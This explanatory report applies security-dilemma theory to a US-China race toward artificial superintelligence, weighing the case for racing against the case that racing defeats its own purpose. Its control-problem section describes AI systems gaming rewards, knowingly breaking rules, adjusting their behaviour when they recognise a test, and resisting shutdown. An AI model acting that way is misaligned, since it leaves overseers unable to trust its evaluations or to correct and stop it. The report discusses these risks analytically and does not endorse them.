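# The security dilemma in a race to artificial superintelligence, and its cost to safety

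## What a security dilemma is and why superintelligence could sharpen it

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. International relations scholars have used the idea since the early Cold War to explain how governments that want little more than safety can end up in arms races, and sometimes in wars. In recent years, a number of writers have applied it to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built ASI, but if a government tried to build it for its own protection, rivals might think that government was preparing to dominate them and build their own. Most of this writing focuses on the United States and China.

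A race to superintelligence would carry a danger that earlier arms races did not, because a superintelligent system, unlike a battleship or a missile, could have aims of its own. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would do what its makers intend, and a race could use up the time and effort needed to find out.

### Fear without an aggressor

Scholars trace the security dilemma to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. John Herz named the dilemma and described how it works in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, groups that live side by side without a common authority have to worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst. The competition can start even if no group is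 greedy, and it has no natural stopping point because no group in such a world can ever feel entirely safe.

The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view at about the same time but put more weight on what leaders fail to see. Butterfield (1950) wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that people in the middle of a war notice only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, a historian often finds that each side was half right, though one was perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that an underlying predicament had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield later called one part of this predicament the "irreducible dilemma". Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that this is the inability of one set of leaders to enter into the "counter-fear" of another. A government knows that it means no harm, so it struggles to believe that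 anyone could sincerely fear it. It gives itself the benefit of the doubt but doesn't extend this to its rival, whose motives may be peaceful today and different in ten years.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis then asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He notes that a householder who puts bars on the windows or moves to a safer neighbourhood alarms only criminals, whereas states seldom have such harmless precautions. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies. Germany was vulnerable in all three ways and built a powerful fleet of its own. The British thought this fleet could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that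 a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges the British position "half correct". He does not excuse German policy, and he agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain. But the British overlooked that the Royal Navy held German trade and colonies hostage in every quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

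Two games help describe such situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual build-up. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and arms only if it expects the other to arm. The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together but will lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A prisoner's dilemma played only once has a single equilibrium, in which both arm. A trust dilemma has two, mutual restraint and mutual arming, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

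Officials do not always notice whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson argued that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only it built a railway, and Russia a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before, but Nicholson still preferred that to letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. The memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side would build. The two dilemmas differ in whether each side would prefer that outcome to building alone.

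### Attack, defence and the four worlds

Anarchy is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why arms races come and go. Jervis proposed two variables that might. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which depends partly on cost. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of attack. If one side spends an extra 100 dollars, its rival can restore its own safety with 50, the first side can answer that with 25, and the build-up dies out. If it instead takes two dollars of defence to offset one of attack, the replies grow to 200 and then 400, and the race escalates. The advantage also depends on timing. If the side that strikes first gains a great deal, a crisis becomes dangerous even when nobody wants a war.

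The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and what it builds gives them some evidence of its intentions. A potential aggressor has to acquire visibly offensive weapons before attacking, which usually takes time and so gives warning. The two variables together produce four possible worlds.

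| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety arm and behave like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but states may find policies that leave all of them tolerably safe |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get some warning | Doubly stable |

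Jervis thought that most of history fits the world in which defence is stronger but defensive forces look like offensive ones, because the troops and mobile guns that back up a fortress can also support an attack. No case completely matches the doubly dangerous world, but Europe before 1914 resembles it, largely because of mistaken beliefs. Leaders expected the next war to be short and easy, and they thought that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments of 1914 had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable world, with no reason to hurry. This is perhaps the most useful part of the theory for this report, because it means that a belief about a technology can start a race even if the belief is false.

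No country can defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but it can deter one if it could still retaliate afterwards, so the ability to retaliate serves as its defence. Jervis considered submarine missiles almost purely defensive, since they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon for attacking the other side's missile submarines. By the same logic, a shield over a state's own cities counts as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack.

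Another part of Jervis's theory that bears directly on AI is how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. Jervis believed that fear of this loss drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive a broken promise can wait to see what its rival does, while a fragile state has to react to the earliest ambiguous sign. This was the central disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

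### What superintelligence would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Those who expect ASI to follow soon after AGI usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems themselves improve AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a loop in which AI systems help with AI research and engineering, which produces better systems that help more. The loop could work through better algorithms, better chip designs and greater capacity to manufacture chips. The usual reason for expecting it to speed up once AI matches human researchers, which Mateusz gives in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, is that developers can run many copies of one system and each copy can think much faster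 than a person. Rendall and colleagues write that early stages of the process are arguably visible in coding agents' current work on AI engineering. They also acknowledge sceptics, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

An intelligence explosion matters to governments mainly because it might give one state a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Mateusz). The holder could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to leap so quickly that other states could neither keep pace nor intervene in time, and the new system would have to undermine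 their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Analysts dispute whether ASI could do either, but states might act on a mistaken belief that it could, just as the generals of 1914 wrongly believed that attacking would give them the advantage.

If governments come to believe this, the first variable to worsen is how easily they can tell attack from defence. The distinction is hard to draw even for ordinary arms. Booth and Wheeler give the example of American missile defence, which the George W. Bush administration presented as protection against a few missiles from Iran or North Korea, and which critics saw as a shield that could one day cover a disarming first strike. A superintelligent system would have a much wider range of uses than a missile interceptor. Skill at designing medicines is close to skill at designing pathogens, and a system that finds flaws in a country's own networks in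 order to repair them can find the same flaws in another country's. Even if a government sincerely said its ASI was for hospitals and cyber defence, the system would be just as capable of attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that outsiders could readily distinguish an ASI project from ordinary civilian AI. If they are right, rivals could learn that a project exists, which would help, but they still would not know what its owner would use it for.

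Rivals would also have trouble judging how far the project had got. Unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and existing methods for measuring what an AI system can do are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead, and in a crisis each might think it would win. Hidden cyberattacks make this worse, because a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. In Jervis's more hopeful cases, states can observe something of their rivals' military preparations. Where defence is strong, neighbours can learn something from the level of arms spending, and where offensive weapons look different, the time it takes to build them gives warning. An intelligence explosion might take place largely in software, inside existing data centres, and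 leave little of either signal.

A state with a lead could promise not to exploit it, but no one could hold it to that promise. This is an old problem under anarchy. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that a state can neither rule out that others will turn aggressive nor credibly guarantee that it will stay peaceful itself. Ordinarily, the victims of a broken promise can rearm, find allies or fight. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition make those responses useless, so the promise would rest on goodwill alone for as long as the advantage lasted. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might give countries new ways to make binding commitments, but these would have to exist, and rivals would have to trust them, before anyone took the lead.

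A decisive advantage would favour attack over defence about as much as any technology could. The loser would have no margin of safety and no second chance, a stronger form of what advocates of the hydrogen bomb feared. If the lead grew by itself, the state that fell behind would also have to spend more each month to catch up, the reverse of what happens when defence has the advantage. States would be tempted to attack preventively, to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. On these assumptions, ASI belongs in the doubly dangerous world. But Katzke and Futerman observe that if capability rose gradually, other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity, and some writers hope to steer AI towards forms that favour the defender. Rivals would then still find it hard to read each other's intentions, but being second would no longer be fatal.

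### The control problem

ASI might not work as a weapon, though the argument so far has assumed that it would. The control problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend and can still be corrected. One part of it, value loading, is giving the system the goals its makers want it to have.

Rendall and colleagues compare a badly specified goal to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, best known from Goethe's ballad. The apprentice enchants a broom and orders it to fetch water for a bath. The broom keeps fetching water after the bath is full and the floor is flooding, because the order didn't say when to stop. This is a failure of value loading, because the goal the apprentice gave was not the goal he had in mind. He has also forgotten the word that would halt the broom, and when he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry water. By then he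 has also lost control, meaning that he can no longer restrain or correct what he started.

Making an AI system more intelligent would not necessarily make it do what its makers want, because it might understand their intentions and still pursue the objective they actually gave it. In reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI, developers reward a system for some measurable stand-in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues report that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. Developers can also see what a system does during training but learn little about why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Testing offers limited reassurance, because the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour to it.

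The main worry is that a very capable system would harm people without malice, as a side effect of some other aim, for instance by consuming resources they need. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running. The likelihood of such an outcome is contested, and Rendall and colleagues do not treat it as certain, but the possibility changes the security dilemma. In the classic version, a state that arms frightens its neighbour and becomes less safe because of how the neighbour responds. A state that built an ASI it could not control would endanger itself directly, even if the neighbour did nothing, and would endanger the neighbour even if its own intentions were peaceful. Rendall and colleagues suggest there could even be a security dilemma between humans and the system itself, with people afraid that the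 AI would gain power over them and the AI anticipating that they might shut it down.

### Whether firmness restrains a rival or frightens it

When a government cannot be sure of its rival's intentions, Booth and Wheeler say, its leaders must first interpret what the rival is doing and then decide whether to show strength or offer reassurance. Leaders who wrongly suspect a rival can create hostility that neither side wanted, while trusting a hostile rival can leave their state vulnerable.

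Scholars have built a model around each of these errors. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but firmness increases fear. Each new measure looks threatening to the other side, which responds, and its response then seems to confirm the original suspicion. Jervis illustrates the thinking behind this with a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that believes its own arms are plainly defensive will treat any objection to them as evidence of hostile intent. It will also see no drawback to arming except the expense, so when in doubt it will buy more arms.

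In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor, or would become one given the chance, and restraint invites aggression. The standard case is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders tended to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy was a good way to avoid a needless quarrel with a Germany that accepted the existing order. Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe" because Hitler's Germany wanted to overturn that order.

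So the same policy can be wise or ruinous depending on the rival, and watching the rival's conduct often does not settle which it is. Jervis pointed out in 2001 that hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or from the fear of loss. Historians may be unable to tell which, even from the archives. The Cuban missile crisis at first looks like a security dilemma, in which each side merely wanted to keep the other in check. Later scholarship indicated that Khrushchev also had an offensive motive, to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin. But his reasons for caring so much about Berlin included defensive ones, such as keeping West Germany without nuclear weapons and propping up East Germany. If historians can disagree about this with the documents available, intelligence analysts are poorly placed to judge the purpose of a foreign AI programme.

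A harder case is what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for security, but technology, shifts in relative power or their own demands for safety prevent such a settlement. Better communication does not help much, because the fear does not come from a misunderstanding. An ASI race could be like this if each government believed it would be safe only by building ASI first, since only one of them can be first.

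The two models reflect two broader views of states. Defensive realism holds that states put their survival first and act mainly to prevent threats to it, so they have reason to accept restraint when it is safe. Offensive realism, the bleaker view, holds that because no state can be sure of another's future intentions, a prudent state mistrusts all the others, gathers as much power as it can and takes advantage of them when it is safe to do so. Booth and Wheeler call this logic "fatalist" and contrast it with the view that rules and institutions can dampen the competition for a time but never end it.

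According to Katzke and Futerman, advocates of an American race to ASI mostly assume defensive realism rather than the bleaker theory. They argue that the United States has to build ASI to prevent adversaries from using one against it, not to conquer others. Defensive motives do not guarantee moderate behaviour, however. Jervis argued that when expansion seems to be the only way to be safe, states that are content with what they have must act like aggressors, even if they would gladly give up the chance to expand in exchange for a guarantee of their security.

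## The case for getting there first

If only one state can be first to ASI, and every other state would then live at its mercy, each has an obvious reason to try. Most people who make this argument in public are American, and few of them welcome a race. They think that one has started or soon will, and that the United States and its allies should win it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody is going to build ASI, probably within years.
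2. The first state to hold it could dominate all the others.
3. The rival will keep building whatever anyone else does.
4. A world in which the rival won would be intolerable.
5. Therefore one's own side has to lead.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If a state could survive coming second, it could safely wait, and if its rival were willing to stop, both could. Unlike Nicholson in his memorandum on the Seistan railway, advocates of an ASI race consider the possibility that neither side builds, but they believe the rival would build anyway.

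### From an essay to a recommendation to Congress

The argument reached a wide audience in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay of about 160 pages by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage and that China still had a chance of building it first. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. The military advantage would come from the advances these systems made in every field of science and technology. If China built them first, the result might be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. In an interview excerpted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), he said that the stakes included "whether liberal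 democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

Aschenbrenner thought the race would be dangerous. He described reliable control of systems much smarter than people as an unsolved technical problem. He believed researchers could solve it, but warned that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion could easily be catastrophic. He also thought American caution would do little good if a rival could steal the finished system, and he complained that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought. He expected the government to recognize these problems by about 2027 and start a national project, backed by a coalition of democracies. He considered an all-out race with the CCP the lucky outcome, compared with all-out war.

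In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China, made a similar proposal in its annual report. It recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition comes close to ASI. The Commission wanted the government to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The Commission can only advise, but its report gave the idea of a government race more official standing than an essay could.

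### How advocates defend the premises now

Much of the current case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (Murrell, 2025) points out, with some sarcasm, that Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict. That competition is a reason to examine the premises of the case closely.

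The evidence that very powerful AI is coming has grown since 2024. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. He expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that matches Nobel laureates across many fields. This is closer to many copies of an AGI than to a single superintelligent machine, but the argument for getting there first would apply to it in the same way.

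In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei illustrates how such a system could bring dominance by imagining a country with 100 million of these geniuses. It could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research and 10 million on making drones, and still have 70 million left. A nation three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In a 2025 essay that Murrell quotes, Amodei also suggested that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains how a lead could last: more computing power lets a lab run more experiments, the experiments turn up better algorithms, and AI systems that do research themselves will speed up this cycle. These are forecasts and analogies, though, since no country has yet held such a lead over another great power.

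Amodei's view of whether anyone can slow down has shifted. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, he described the United States and China as in a "Hobbesian international anarchy" and expected them to race unless somebody produced compelling evidence that AI threatened both. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still considered slowing down essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he wanted American companies to slow down somewhat and governments to seek coordination with China, but he still expects Chinese projects to keep going if American ones simply stop.

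Some evidence for this comes from the Chinese side. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He added that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone. Liu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he was thinking of companies more than states. Still, his reasoning is much like Amodei's, and both men give distrust of the other side as a reason to continue.

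Anthropic argues that a Chinese victory would be intolerable because authoritarian rule has so far depended on human enforcers, and powerful AI could remove this limit. It notes that security agencies in Xinjiang already use facial recognition and biometric data for surveillance that people alone could not manage. In a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that Chinese projects would endanger the world whether they failed or succeeded at alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. If they succeeded, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

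Anthropic supports the first half of this with figures. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measured how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its developer could control ASI. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control, and disputes his claim that American firms are "carefully preventing" the problem. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that although growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about safety, their worry has not produced safety practices on a par with American ones.

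### Three things that "leading" can mean

People who say that America must lead may want it to keep a general technological lead, to have the best AI models, or to build ASI as fast as possible. They often switch between these goals without noticing, although each needs a different argument.

A general lead covers chips, energy, manufacturing and military equipment as well as AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, quotes the president calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Someone can want such a lead without expecting ASI. Even Bauschard, who criticises the race narrative, accepts that democracies need competitive defences and industries. He points out that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories and trained engineers, so the country with the best model is not necessarily the stronger one.

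American officials mostly talk about leading at the AI frontier, which means having the most capable models. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). When Amodei and other executives asked for a slower pace in September, President Trump rejected the idea and put American dominance first (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

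Anthropic describes two scenarios for the AI frontier in 2028. In the hopeful one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls on exporting advanced chips to China and curbed distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't achieve something similar to a large American advance from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States has leverage over China on trade and AI governance.

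In the other scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese labs trail by only a few months, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling cheap models and data centres abroad. But neither side has won outright. Anthropic writes that the word "race" can give the false impression of a finish line, and it expects an ongoing contest in which adoption, exports and political stability matter as well as the models.

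A sprint to ASI makes sense only if some level of capability would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner and the Commission come closest to recommending a sprint. Amodei does not go that far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. So one can want America ahead and still oppose a sprint. Better-equipped Chinese hackers, for example, are a good reason to strengthen American cyber defences, but they do not show that anyone should set off an intelligence explosion.

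### How a lead could buy safety

Supporters respond to the widespread fear that a race would produce unsafe systems by arguing that a leader can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner had already argued in *Situational Awareness* that safety would require a healthy lead, and Amodei gave an example in his ChinaTalk interview. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be a year and a half ahead. If it is level with its rival, spending those six months would put it behind, and it would also have to worry that the rival's systems are unsafe. Anthropic adds that a close race would put more pressure on companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments more reluctant to regulate.

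A state can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei acknowledged that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. This is why he favours export controls, which widen the lead without making American labs go faster.

Shultz quotes him as writing in September 2026 that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, because a longer one would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Slowing down in 2023 made little sense to him, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study such failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously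 wrong.

Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and in May 2026 it put the lead at several months or more. Amodei would like a slowdown of a year or two, which could use up the entire lead the company hopes for. By his own rule, the United States probably could not slow down for that long alone, so China would have to slow down too. This fits his more recent position. He said in December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

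However, a slowdown might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. If, to use made-up numbers, American labs stood still for six months and this set Chinese labs back by two, the lead would shrink by four months. How much China slowed would depend on how much its labs rely on American models. It would slow less if Washington managed to block distillation, as Anthropic wants.

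Supporters also expect a lead to help in negotiations, since a state that cannot win a race has more to gain from limiting it. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defence and the economic benefits of AI among its members and deny chips to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and he hopes staying outside would become less and less attractive.

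The evidence on this is so far thin and mixed. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though it is hard to know whether the American lead contributed. That same month Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. Beijing dismissed this as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* thought that Americans on both sides of the pacing debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

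### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it uses the time for safety. They could just as easily use it to get further ahead. The beliefs that motivate the race make this more likely, because someone who thinks the winner will dominate the world and the loser will never recover will find it hard to give up any of the lead. Some commentators already oppose giving up any of it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to Amodei's limited slowdown. If every delay counts as a gift to the rival, then no lead is large enough to justify slowing down.

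A national lead over China also does not protect companies from one another. An American lab that paused for six months might stay ahead of DeepSeek and still fall behind OpenAI or Google. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

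Amodei answers that the law can make companies use their lead for safety. American companies are subject to a higher authority, unlike China and the United States themselves. He told ChinaTalk that legislation could bind all the companies at once, so each would know that the others were taking the same precautions. His 2026 essays propose risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on the pace of development, and outside evaluators who work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already brought in such evaluators, and it has delayed training its next model. Amodei also argues that a leading company can get others to adopt good practices, because recruits and customers start to expect them elsewhere, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

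Karpf replies that supervisors restrain banks only because governments can impose serious penalties, which voluntary monitoring lacks. In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei published his outline for binding legislation two months later. Until Congress passes something like it, each company will decide for itself how much of the American lead to give up for safety.

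## The case that a race defeats its own purpose

Supporters of racing mostly defend it as the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is not. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A state that raced under these conditions would have to avoid a war with rivals who saw its project as a mortal threat, then keep control of the finished system, and then stop that system from destroying the state's own form of government. Supporters cannot answer this argument by stressing how powerful ASI would be, because more power makes all three problems worse.

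### War with a rival

Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might defeat China in an all-out war, but China's nuclear weapons deter it because the United States is not willing to lose a major city. An ASI that could disable China's nuclear forces would remove that deterrent. Chinese leaders who expected this could submit permanently or try to stop the project. To stop it, they would have to act before it was finished, because afterwards they would have nothing left to threaten with.

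China might gamble on a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman imagine it striking data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington would not escalate. Some American advocates have already given China reason to worry. In 2024 Amodei wrote of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the period after the Soviet collapse when the United States had no equal. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players in a game don't face the consequences of a war.

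According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a significant risk of war only if at least one of these conditions held:

- Its rivals had not grasped what ASI would mean. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the main reason for racing would disappear.
- It could hide how far it had got. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch electricity use, supply chains and the movements of leading researchers. Even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.
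- Its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning that they would rather compete than attack. This could happen, but only in a close contest in which both sides put almost everything into speed.

The last condition is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who want a lead large enough to use part of it for safety. China would see from a lead that large that it was about to lose. Espionage creates a similar problem. The lead will shrink if China can steal American models, but security good enough to prevent theft makes an attack more tempting, and gathering the project into a few guarded sites makes it an easier target.

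The United States might also avoid provoking its adversaries by convincing them that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether it could. States usually show good faith by making sacrifices that an insincere state would refuse to make. That does not work well here, because an aggressive state would gladly make the same sacrifices to gain time until it could dominate everyone. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, and having the power might change even a sincere government's mind. Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a state would forfeit if it broke its word, though even these might be small compared with what it stood to gain. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure whether ASI would be decisive or whether the United States would abuse it, since such a rival needs less reassurance.

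Analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a study by the think tank RAND, finds that the probability is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If so, the leading state may be a greater threat to peace than the state falling behind.

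Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war, partly because an attack might not work and partly because policymakers may dismiss ASI as science fiction. But they think a government that could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Disbelief in ASI is also unreliable protection against such a war, and it is weaker now that the White House has an executive order on "super intelligence".

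The political scientist Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if ASI could never carry out such a strike. The racing state would then be risking war for an advantage it could not gain.

### Why a decisive system would be the hardest to control

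Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects ASI to be decisive should think the risk of a state losing control of it is higher than someone who does not. The harm from losing control would be greater, since a system that could overwhelm the world's strongest militaries could also overwhelm the state that built it. They take no position on how likely a state is to lose control.

Losing control would also be more likely. To be decisive, an ASI would have to defeat whatever its rivals had at that moment, including their own advanced AI, and any coalition they could form. If those rivals were only a few months behind, a few months would have to make an enormous difference, which would probably take an intelligence explosion. But a method that controls one system may fail on a far more capable one, and at that speed researchers would have very little time to find a replacement. Progress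 slow enough to give them that time would probably also let rivals keep up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. If racing doubles the speed of AI progress, a generation that would have lasted a year before a better one replaced it lasts only six months. Researchers will then have learned less by the time any given level of capability arrives. Amodei is right that they need capable models to study, but they also need time to study them.

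AI systems might make up for some of the lost time by doing safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that fierce competition would push states to use most of their AI labour to improve capabilities and fend off adversaries. They add that much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping.

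The risk of losing control also makes a decisive advantage less likely, because a state has that advantage only while it controls the system that provides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore doubt that an intelligence explosion would bring dominance as reliably as supporters of racing assume, even if it put one state far ahead.

### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could endanger liberal democracy, though protecting it is the usual reason for wanting America to win. An ASI able to dominate foreign armies could dominate domestic institutions too. A company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment that controlled it would have the same sort of advantage over the rest of the United States that the United States had over China, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine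 America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, they ask how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled ASI, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it.

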